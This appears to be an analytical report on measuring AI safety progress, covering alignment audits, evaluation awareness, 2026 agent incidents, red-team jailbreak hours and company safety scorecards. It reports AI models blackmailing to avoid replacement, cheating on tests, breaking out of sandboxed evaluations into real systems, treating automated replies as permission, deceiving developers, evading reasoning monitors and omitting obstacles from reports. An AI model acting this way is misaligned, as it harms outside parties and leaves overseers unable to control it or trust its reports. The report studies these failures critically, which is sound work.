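Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had worried that heavy use of reinforcement learning would produce agents that pursue their own goals and hide them. Early models trained this way seemed to support this concern. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. Leike wrote an internal memo about the concern in 2025, which he now says "didn't age well". Developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning through that year, but audit scores improved.

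He attributes much of the improvement to simple fixes. Some models had tried to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added example conversations, new reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for its reward models, and this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost zero in Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure available, and says it has guided Anthropic's work on alignment. But a developer that keeps correcting the faults its audits detect will see its scores improve even if other faults remain, so the scores are better evidence about known faults than about unknown ones.

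His optimism also has limits. He writes that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Anthropic's research made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and aligning systems far more capable than people remains unsolved. He thinks developers only need to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they can trust to continue the work.

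*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) agrees that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. According to *Section 4a*'s summary of Anthropic's assessment, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If a model misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by 50%.

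### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at first continued the favourable trend. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 73 flags for more serious misbehaviour for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall from 1.35 to 0.63 per thousand tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. However, Astra had more flags for searching for credentials.

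OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident and ran it without the usual safeguards. Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of runs and Astra in none, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*.

AISI found the opposite order. It gave the models a security test in a simulated environment and limited which systems they could attack. Some models went outside those limits and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages are consistent with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each. With that many runs, the 95% intervals would be about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due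 to chance, though its size is uncertain.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so these aren't estimates of how often the public product would carry one out. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

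Part of the rise may reflect skill, because failed attacks don't count as completed and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity in general from Astra, including the use of fake identities to deceive developers.

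The two tests also differ in that OpenAI based its own on an incident it already knew about and could prepare for. A model can improve on a known failure without improving on related ones. AISI says that fully assessing a model requires finding failures that earlier models didn't have, and calls this an urgent open question.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release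 over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It also reveals a bias in trends across released models. When a developer holds back models that do badly, the published series improves even if training has become no more reliable. Leike mentions a similar case in which early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and Anthropic corrected most of it before release. A series that included every model a company trained would better measure how mature its alignment training is.

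### When a lower score means less

Evaluation awareness, which may have lowered o3's rate of covert actions, can also distort a comparison between two models. Let a be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises as tests, k its rate of misbehaviour in those, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is

m = ak + (1 − a)u

Suppose models misbehave in 2% of the tests they recognise (k) and 10% of those they don't (u). A model that recognises 20% of tests has a measured rate of misbehaviour of 8.4%. If its successor recognises 60%, the measured rate falls by 38%, to 5.2%, even though both models misbehave equally often when they think a situation is real.

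The effect of evaluation awareness on the measured rate depends on the starting level of awareness as well as the increase. Mythos Preview showed about 30% more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6. In this example, a 30% increase from 20% to 26% would lower the measured rate by 6%, but one from 60% to 78% would lower it by 28%.

Anthropic has some evidence that the effect is modest in its own models. It found that one set of training data had caused much of the evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, and removed it. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, the measured rate should have risen, but Leike reports that the model became less misaligned. (The change in data may also have altered its behaviour directly.)

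The realism changes in Petri 2.0 provide a second check. They reduced the evaluation awareness of Claude models by a median of 47.3%, while misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most of the models tested. In the example above, cutting awareness from 60% by that proportion would raise the measured rate from 5.2% to 7.5%. But the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, which could have offset any rise in misbehaviour from lower awareness. Anthropic also counted only the awareness that models put into words, and it has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken awareness.

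Many audits and monitors rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If that reasoning becomes less informative, they may detect a smaller share of misbehaviour. For a model that misbehaves in 10% of tasks, a monitor that catches 90% of cases records a rate of 9%, while one that catches 60% records 6%. Less informative reasoning also makes evaluation awareness harder to count, so the recorded rates of misbehaviour and evaluation awareness can both fall even if the model has not improved.

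OpenAI reported changes of both kinds in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But OpenAI also found that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more often omitted known obstacles from reports on its work. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible because the tests have probably become less able to reveal faults, but nobody has measured by how much.

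Anthropic's overall judgement also allows for this uncertainty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing the company's August risk assessment. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of that assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

### The incidents of 2026

Of the available indicators, incidents come closest to measuring outcomes. The best known began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face. Logan Graham, who leads a testing team at Anthropic, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

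Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations that should have had no internet access. It eventually identified four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. UK AISI had its own incident on a single hacking challenge, where it found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

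By the end of September, OpenAI had linked its agents to intrusions into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, and said the agents had targeted websites of two US federal agencies. It also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases, some of them on US government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around data access restrictions. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Engadget mentions a much more serious case, an AI-powered hack that took down some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

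Most of the disclosed intrusions started in tests or internal use, often with safeguards reduced. OpenAI says its incidents at outside testers did not reflect ordinary deployment. The intrusions are therefore a poor guide to how often released products cause harm, but they show that developers and testers failed to contain their own agents. The ability to contain agents is a part of readiness that a behavioural audit doesn't measure.

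### From a count to a rate

Even the number of incidents depends on who counts them. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists all 19 actions at AISI as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also tracks hazards, meaning events that might lead to harm. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records the model's release, and OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), added four days later, covers the controversy over it. Counting entries would therefore give Astra's release twice the weight of the 19 actions at AISI.

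A consistent count would still need a denominator. The number of reported incidents is roughly

reported incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents reported

Consider two invented years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Share of incidents reported | 20% | 80% |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Agent tasks | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 50 | 10 |
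| Unsupervised hours per task | 1 | 4 |
| Incidents per million unsupervised hours | 50 | 2.5 |

Reports quadrupled, but the actual number of incidents stayed the same and the rate per task fell by four-fifths. If the reporting share had stayed at 20%, the second year's reports would have meant 200 incidents, and the rate per task would have fallen only from 50 to 40 per million. The best measure depends on the question. Incidents per hour indicate how reliably agents behave when left alone, but the total matters more to the people the agents harm.

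Reporting effort clearly changed in 2026, because companies searched for incidents after the first disclosures. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is about one incident per 2.3 million transcripts, but many of those transcripts may have contained a web address without giving Claude any way to attack a real system. The rate among runs where Claude had that opportunity could be far higher.

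AISI's incident has a clearer denominator because AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent). This is a rate for one challenge at one date, so it can't show whether agents are getting safer. On 1 October, UK AISI announced that it had since changed the security of its evaluations. Better containment should reduce real-world incidents even if the agents behave as before, so a lower count next year would be evidence of greater readiness but not necessarily of better alignment.

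## Red-team hours against misuse safeguards, and the confound of capability

Audits and incident counts deal mainly with what models do on their own initiative. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users from getting harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, use other models to monitor conversations, and ban users who keep trying. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these measures, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. AISI's red team reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which makes this one of the few readiness indicators with a physical unit.

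### What an hour of attack measures

Hours of attack allow meaningful ratios, because they have equal steps and a true zero. Unlike pass rates, they also have no ceiling.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sets a demanding criterion for a successful attack. The attack must reliably extract forbidden information, with answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so one toxic reply isn't enough. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

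Red-team hours aren't all equivalent, even when the criterion is fixed, and Xander Davies, who leads the red team, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The number of hours depends on what the attackers know. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. An outsider would have none of this help. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

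Attackers also improve. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. When a red team becomes more skilled, the hours it needs to break safeguards understate how much the safeguards have improved. Those hours might still be the right measure of readiness, since criminals can learn too.

Expert hours don't include the computing used to find jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In its work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 chip hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. Nobody has a way to convert chip hours into expert hours. If software takes over more of the search, the expert time needed could fall even when the safeguards haven't changed.

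### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, here called Model A and Model B. Both tests concerned biological misuse. An expert broke Model A in 10 minutes with a vulnerability that was already public. Model B took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, so AISI describes the difference as about 40 times more expert effort. Over half a year, that gives

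r = ln 40 / 0.5 = 7.4 per year

and a doubling time of 0.693 / 7.4 = 0.094 years, or about 1.1 months. The UK government presented the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. If the same growth continued for two more years, 7 hours would become 18 million hours, or about 2,000 years of work without a break.

Two systems can't establish such a trend, partly because luck affects how long an attack takes and AISI gives only one time for each model. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of trying, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by at least the observed factor of 42 (7 hours against 10 minutes) in about 1 in 20 comparisons. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. Model B's resistance to known attacks is better evidence of a real improvement than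 the exact ratio.

The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public vulnerability. If that person had needed three hours, the ratio for finding a new attack would be only 2.3, and the doubling time would be about five months.

AISI didn't name the two systems, so part of the difference may also be due to different developers rather than different dates. Davies says that among the latest models, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. If a tenfold difference between developers accounts for part of the 40-fold difference, the remaining fourfold improvement implies a doubling time of three months. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended domains, so even a reliable trend there wouldn't describe safeguards in general.

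### Six hours for GPT-5.5, and newer results in other units

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* announced the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for these safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, which may have been stronger than the six-hour figure suggests.

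It isn't clear what to compare GPT-5.5's six hours with. Model B lasted slightly longer, at 7 hours, which would mean no progress. But in Davies's talk, a model that lasted about five hours on biological misuse lasted about 10 minutes on other harmful requests, and six hours is about 36 times as long as that. Neither comparison is like for like, because the six hours apply to cyber requests, while Model B's test was about biology and Davies's 10 minutes covered a mixture of other requests.

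No title on AISI's list of red-team posts, which runs to 23 November 2026, mentions a newer red-teaming time. The newer evidence comes from developers, who report rates instead. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness.

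However, the choice of prompts can favour the newer model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed jailbreak tests use prompts from attacker models that were told to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expects those earlier models to do worse. If OpenAI built the set behind the 91.5% in the same way, some of the fivefold improvement comes from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, a useful check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker.

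A high refusal rate may also give little protection against someone who keeps trying. If an attack succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that the model withstands n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 8.5%, the model withstands 10 attempts 41% of the time and 50 attempts about 1% of the time. With p = 41%, it withstands 10 attempts only 0.5% of the time. OpenAI runs a test of this kind, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. These tests leave out the classifiers that protect the actual product, so they don't show how many hours the whole system would last.

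### How uneven the safeguards are

In AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute cautions that progress is "not universal". Differences between safeguards at about the same date can be nearly as large as the difference between Model A and Model B:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
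| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Model A and Model B, released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |

AISI attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much they invest in defences and which products they protect best. Safeguards also vary by type of request, partly because a developer may build a monitor for only one kind of misuse. It's also easier to block a category with few legitimate uses. A programmer may have good reasons to ask about a security flaw, so a strict filter for cyber requests would block more honest users. Coverage is uneven even within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

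Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, are much harder to protect. Users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse and run it without the developer's monitors. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. AISI found that attacks on these models were very fast. Removing harmful material from the training data may help by keeping the model from learning dangerous skills, but AISI says it is unclear how well this works in practice.

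The weakest safeguard on a sufficiently capable model may matter more for readiness than the strongest one. If four equally capable models withstand 5 hours, 5 hours, 30 minutes and 10 minutes of attack, the average is 2 hours 40 minutes, but an attacker who knows which model is weakest needs only 10 minutes. Raising one model's time from 5 hours to 10 would increase the average, but the attacker would still need only 10 minutes.

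Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders time to prepare for a capability before it becomes available without effective safeguards. AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. An increase from 7 red-team hours to 70 would make the closed model harder to misuse, but wouldn't lengthen that gap.

### Separating safety from capability

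Differential safety progress, the part of a safety gain that capability doesn't explain, is easy to overstate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. To find out which safety benchmarks allow this, they compared each one with a measure of general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
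2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Each model's weighted total became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The capability score of model i is

C_i = Σ_j w_j B_ij

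where B_ij is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is the benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' capability results. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

The agreement between rankings is Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the first to fifth most capable of five models rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 80%. If the safety ranking were exactly the reverse of the capability ranking, ρ would be −100%.

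For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Their main results for chat models fall into three groups:

| Safety property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
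| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising models on hard questions | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Social bias | Three benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
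| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and RMS calibration error were largely separable from it. Safety scores for sycophancy and weapons-related knowledge fell as models became more capable. Reducing sycophancy in a more capable model therefore goes against the trend, and is stronger evidence of differential progress than a higher score on TruthfulQA.

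The choice of metric can decide the result. A well-calibrated model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. If a model is right with probability q whenever it claims confidence c, its expected Brier score for being right or wrong is

(q − c)² + q(1 − q)

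and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and claims 95% scores 0.0475. The score improves fivefold even though both models are perfectly calibrated.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

A high correlation could also arise because developers of more capable models do more safety training. Ren and colleagues found some evidence against this as the main explanation by repeating the analysis on base models, which have not been through chat training. The correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, and it was −65.6% for sycophancy.

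The estimates are less precise than the decimals suggest. With 26 models, a correlation of 33% has a 95% interval of roughly −7% to 64%, even if the models are independent. Several of the models came from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 40% cutoff is therefore unreliable for classifying individual benchmarks, although those near 80% are hardly affected.

Ren and colleagues' data don't support their broader claim that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. The two alignment benchmarks they tested measure which answers people or judging models prefer, not whether a model schemes or hides its goals, and those faults could follow a different pattern. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

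The same idea can help correct an estimated rate. If researchers know how a safety score usually changes with capability, they can write

safety = a + b × capability + e

where e is the part that capability doesn't explain. Suppose each capability point normally adds 3 safety points. If a new model gains 4 capability points and 15 safety points, one would expect 12 from capability alone, and the other 3 are differential progress. A report of the full 15 would overstate the contribution of safety work by a factor of five. This correction assumes that b is the same for the new model, and it needs a new estimate whenever training changes a lot.

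### Is the gain in jailbreak resistance differential?

AISI has made a later check using a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The two were only weakly related, with R² = 0.097, meaning that capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. (AISI used GPQA as a capability test, although its creators intended it for research on supervising advanced models. Ren and colleagues found that it does mostly measure capability.)

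An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 31%, and Davies describes the trend as slightly positive. *Safetywashing* reports slightly negative correlations for its three sets of jailbreaks. The models, attacks and types of correlation differ, so the difference in sign may mean little. Neither result suggests that developers can rely on greater capability to stop jailbreaks.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them. Safeguards against biological misuse improved after developers introduced new training such as deliberative alignment, added real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and began repairing known jailbreaks faster. The large differences between request types in the same model are especially good evidence for AISI's conclusion, because the model's general capability is the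 same in both tests. But AISI bases this conclusion on its experience with developers, not on a measured relation between their spending and the hours of red-teaming their systems withstand.

Capability might still make safety effort more productive. Deliberative alignment, for example, needs a model that can reason about its rules, so a weak model might gain less from the same training. A low correlation across models can't rule this out, because developers of equally capable models put very different amounts of effort into safety. Most of the 40-fold difference between Model A and Model B probably still counts as differential safety progress, though its size is a poor guide to the yearly rate.

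### What a benchmark can miss even when capability is accounted for

A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be flawed. In their review, Yu and colleagues found several other faults that affect estimates of progress. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers had already defined, 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and only two look for entirely unforeseen failures. The researchers call these counts indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand, but the imbalance is too large for a few errors to matter.

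About 89% of the benchmarks use fixed data. If the questions enter a later model's training data, that model's score can rise without any general improvement in safety. An expert red team partly avoids this problem because it can look for new attacks on each model. Fixed tests can also saturate. OpenAI introduced harder safety tests after its standard ones nearly did, and it warns against directly comparing scores from different system cards.

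About 68% of the benchmarks use single exchanges, but a person who wants harmful help can ask follow-up questions or split the task into parts. Only 34% specify which risks they leave out. Nearly all mention some uncertainty, but usually in a general disclaimer, without estimating its size.

Yu and colleagues also criticise proxies of proxies, in which a set of prompts represents harm and a pass rate represents the model's behaviour on those prompts. Each step can weaken the link to what happens to people. Their example is American teenagers who ask AI systems for help with their mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. After allowing for how many teenagers use each product and how serious the shortcomings were, they estimated that the potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.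 That estimate uses rough assumptions about usage, and an AI model graded the responses. Much of the difference arises because ChatGPT has far more users, so a developer could halve its failure rate in a year when its users tripled and still expose more people to inadequate help.

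## Expert scorecards of AI companies

Expert scorecards grade the companies that build AI models, including on practices that no benchmark or red-team test of a model would reveal, such as whether employees can safely report a danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, which is enough to look for a trend.

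### How the AI Safety Index is made

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute produces the grades as follows:

1. Staff collect public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a survey. For the July 2026 edition they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.
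2. Outside experts, seven in this edition, review the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain. They decide for themselves how much each indicator should count.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

In December 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67. The 1.22 was for existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI. If that domain made up half of the total instead of a sixth, Anthropic's overall score would be 2.09.

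The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. It also has a stake in the subject. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It had also issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is controllable and has public support, as Cumming wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). Endorsing that statement was one of the indicators in the December 2025 edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. A consistently strict panel would give low grades, but its strictness alone wouldn't distort the trend.

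Mistral, a French developer that came last in 2026, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but a company that releases open models can still publish a full safety framework, as the institute recommends Mistral do.

### Scores across four editions

Six companies appear in every edition. Each cell below gives the overall grade and score, followed by the grade for existential safety.

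| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13); D+ | C+ (2.64); D | C+ (2.67); D | C+ (2.66); D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32); D- | C (2.10); F | C+ (2.31); D | C (2.28); D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55); D | C- (1.76); D- | C (2.08); D | C (2.01); D |
| Meta | F (0.65); F | D (1.06); F | D (1.10); F | D+ (1.32); F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11); F | F (0.62); F | D (1.12); F | D- (0.88); F |
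| xAI | D- (0.75); F | D (1.23); F | D (1.17); F | F (0.65); F |

These figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, the July and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*, and the summary of the 2026 edition. According to the text of the 2026 summary, no company scores above C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is D+.

The average for the six companies in the table rose from 1.25 in December 2024 to 1.63 in July 2026. The average for all graded companies rose only from 1.25 to 1.27 because the institute had added three companies that averaged 0.56 in 2026.

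### Reviewers, indicators and real change

Anthropic's score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 since July 2025. Between the last two editions, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C only because its score crossed 2.3, the boundary between the grades.

Replacing a single reviewer could have a larger effect. If four people grade every domain and someone who grades a full letter lower replaces one of them, every company's score falls by 0.25. Two reviewers left the panel before the July 2026 edition and one joined, and only four people have served on all four panels. The gains since July 2025, 0.18 for OpenAI and 0.25 for Google DeepMind, are therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of a change in the panel.

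Scores rose more between the first two editions, by 0.51 for Anthropic and 0.78 for OpenAI. In the same four-person example, replacing one reviewer would explain OpenAI's rise only if the new reviewer graded it about three letters higher than the old one. That is unlikely, but the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and redesigned some domains, which could have affected the scores.

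Anthropic gained most in transparency, where its grade rose from D+ to A-. This rise of at least two points accounts for at least 0.33 of its overall gain of 0.51. In 2024 the transparency domain included lobbying and testimony to policymakers. In 2025 it covered, among other things, publishing system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model) and reporting incidents. The institute had also lowered the 2024 transparency grade by one step for companies that didn't engage with its survey. Anthropic's risk assessment score fell from 2.67 to 2.50 over the same period.

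Moving an indicator from one domain to another can also change companies' scores. In July 2025, lobbying counted towards governance, and the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers gave it significant weight, which helped Anthropic and hurt OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December, the institute moved lobbying to information sharing. Anthropic's governance score then fell by 0.88, while OpenAI's rose by 0.84 and Google DeepMind's by 0.80. Some of this reflected real changes, since OpenAI had restructured and Google DeepMind had disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy. If the move explained all of it, it would have shifted each company's overall score by about 0.14 through the governance domain.

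OpenAI's early gains were broader than Anthropic's. Its score for safety frameworks rose from 0.90 to 2.00 and then to 2.55, which probably reflects some real improvement. Its score for current harms rose from 1.68 to 3.00 but fell to 1.77 in December 2025, after the institute had replaced two robustness tests and after reports of ChatGPT users harming themselves. The leaders probably improved between 2024 and 2025, but we can't tell from the scores by how much. Since July 2025, any change has been too small to detect.

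xAI's fall of 0.52 in the latest edition is harder to attribute to the panel, because the same reviewers left the leaders' scores almost unchanged. However, xAI had answered the survey in each earlier edition and didn't do so in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledges that poor transparency and poor practice are difficult to tell apart, so xAI may have become less safe, less open, or both.

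### An index of disclosed facts

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less room for judgment. Its researchers ask 100 questions about what a company has disclosed on topics such as its training data and how people use its model. The company earns one point for each answer that meets the stated criterion.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
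| October 2023 | 37 | First edition, with 10 companies |
| May 2024 | 58 | Same questions, 14 companies, which submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | About 40 | Revised questions and a different set of companies |

Most of the 21-point rise in seven months came from new information that companies disclosed during the 2024 process, on an average of 16.6 questions each. Without it, the average score would have been about 41. The new disclosures were real, but the gain may be a one-off because it reflects what companies will reveal when researchers ask them directly.

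The later fall is just as hard to interpret, because the 2025 edition added questions on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. Suppose a company meets 58 criteria, and the researchers replace 30 of those with new ones, of which it meets 12. Its score falls to 40 even though it still discloses everything it did before. Companies may well have become more secretive, but we can't tell by how much from the two averages.

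The two indexes aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used the Stanford score as one of its indicators in 2024. They also show that scores aren't comparable from year to year if the questions change, even when the scores come from checking facts instead of grading practices.

### More safety frameworks, weaker pause pledges

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capability levels to required protections. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, all six companies in the first edition pledged to write one that included conditions for pausing development if they couldn't manage the risks.

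| Edition | Companies with a published framework | What the institute reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 3 of 6 | The three frameworks were insufficient, though effective to some degree |
| July 2025 | 5 of 7 | None defined the conditions for a pause well enough |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8 | Thresholds were typically vague or not tied to measurable risk |
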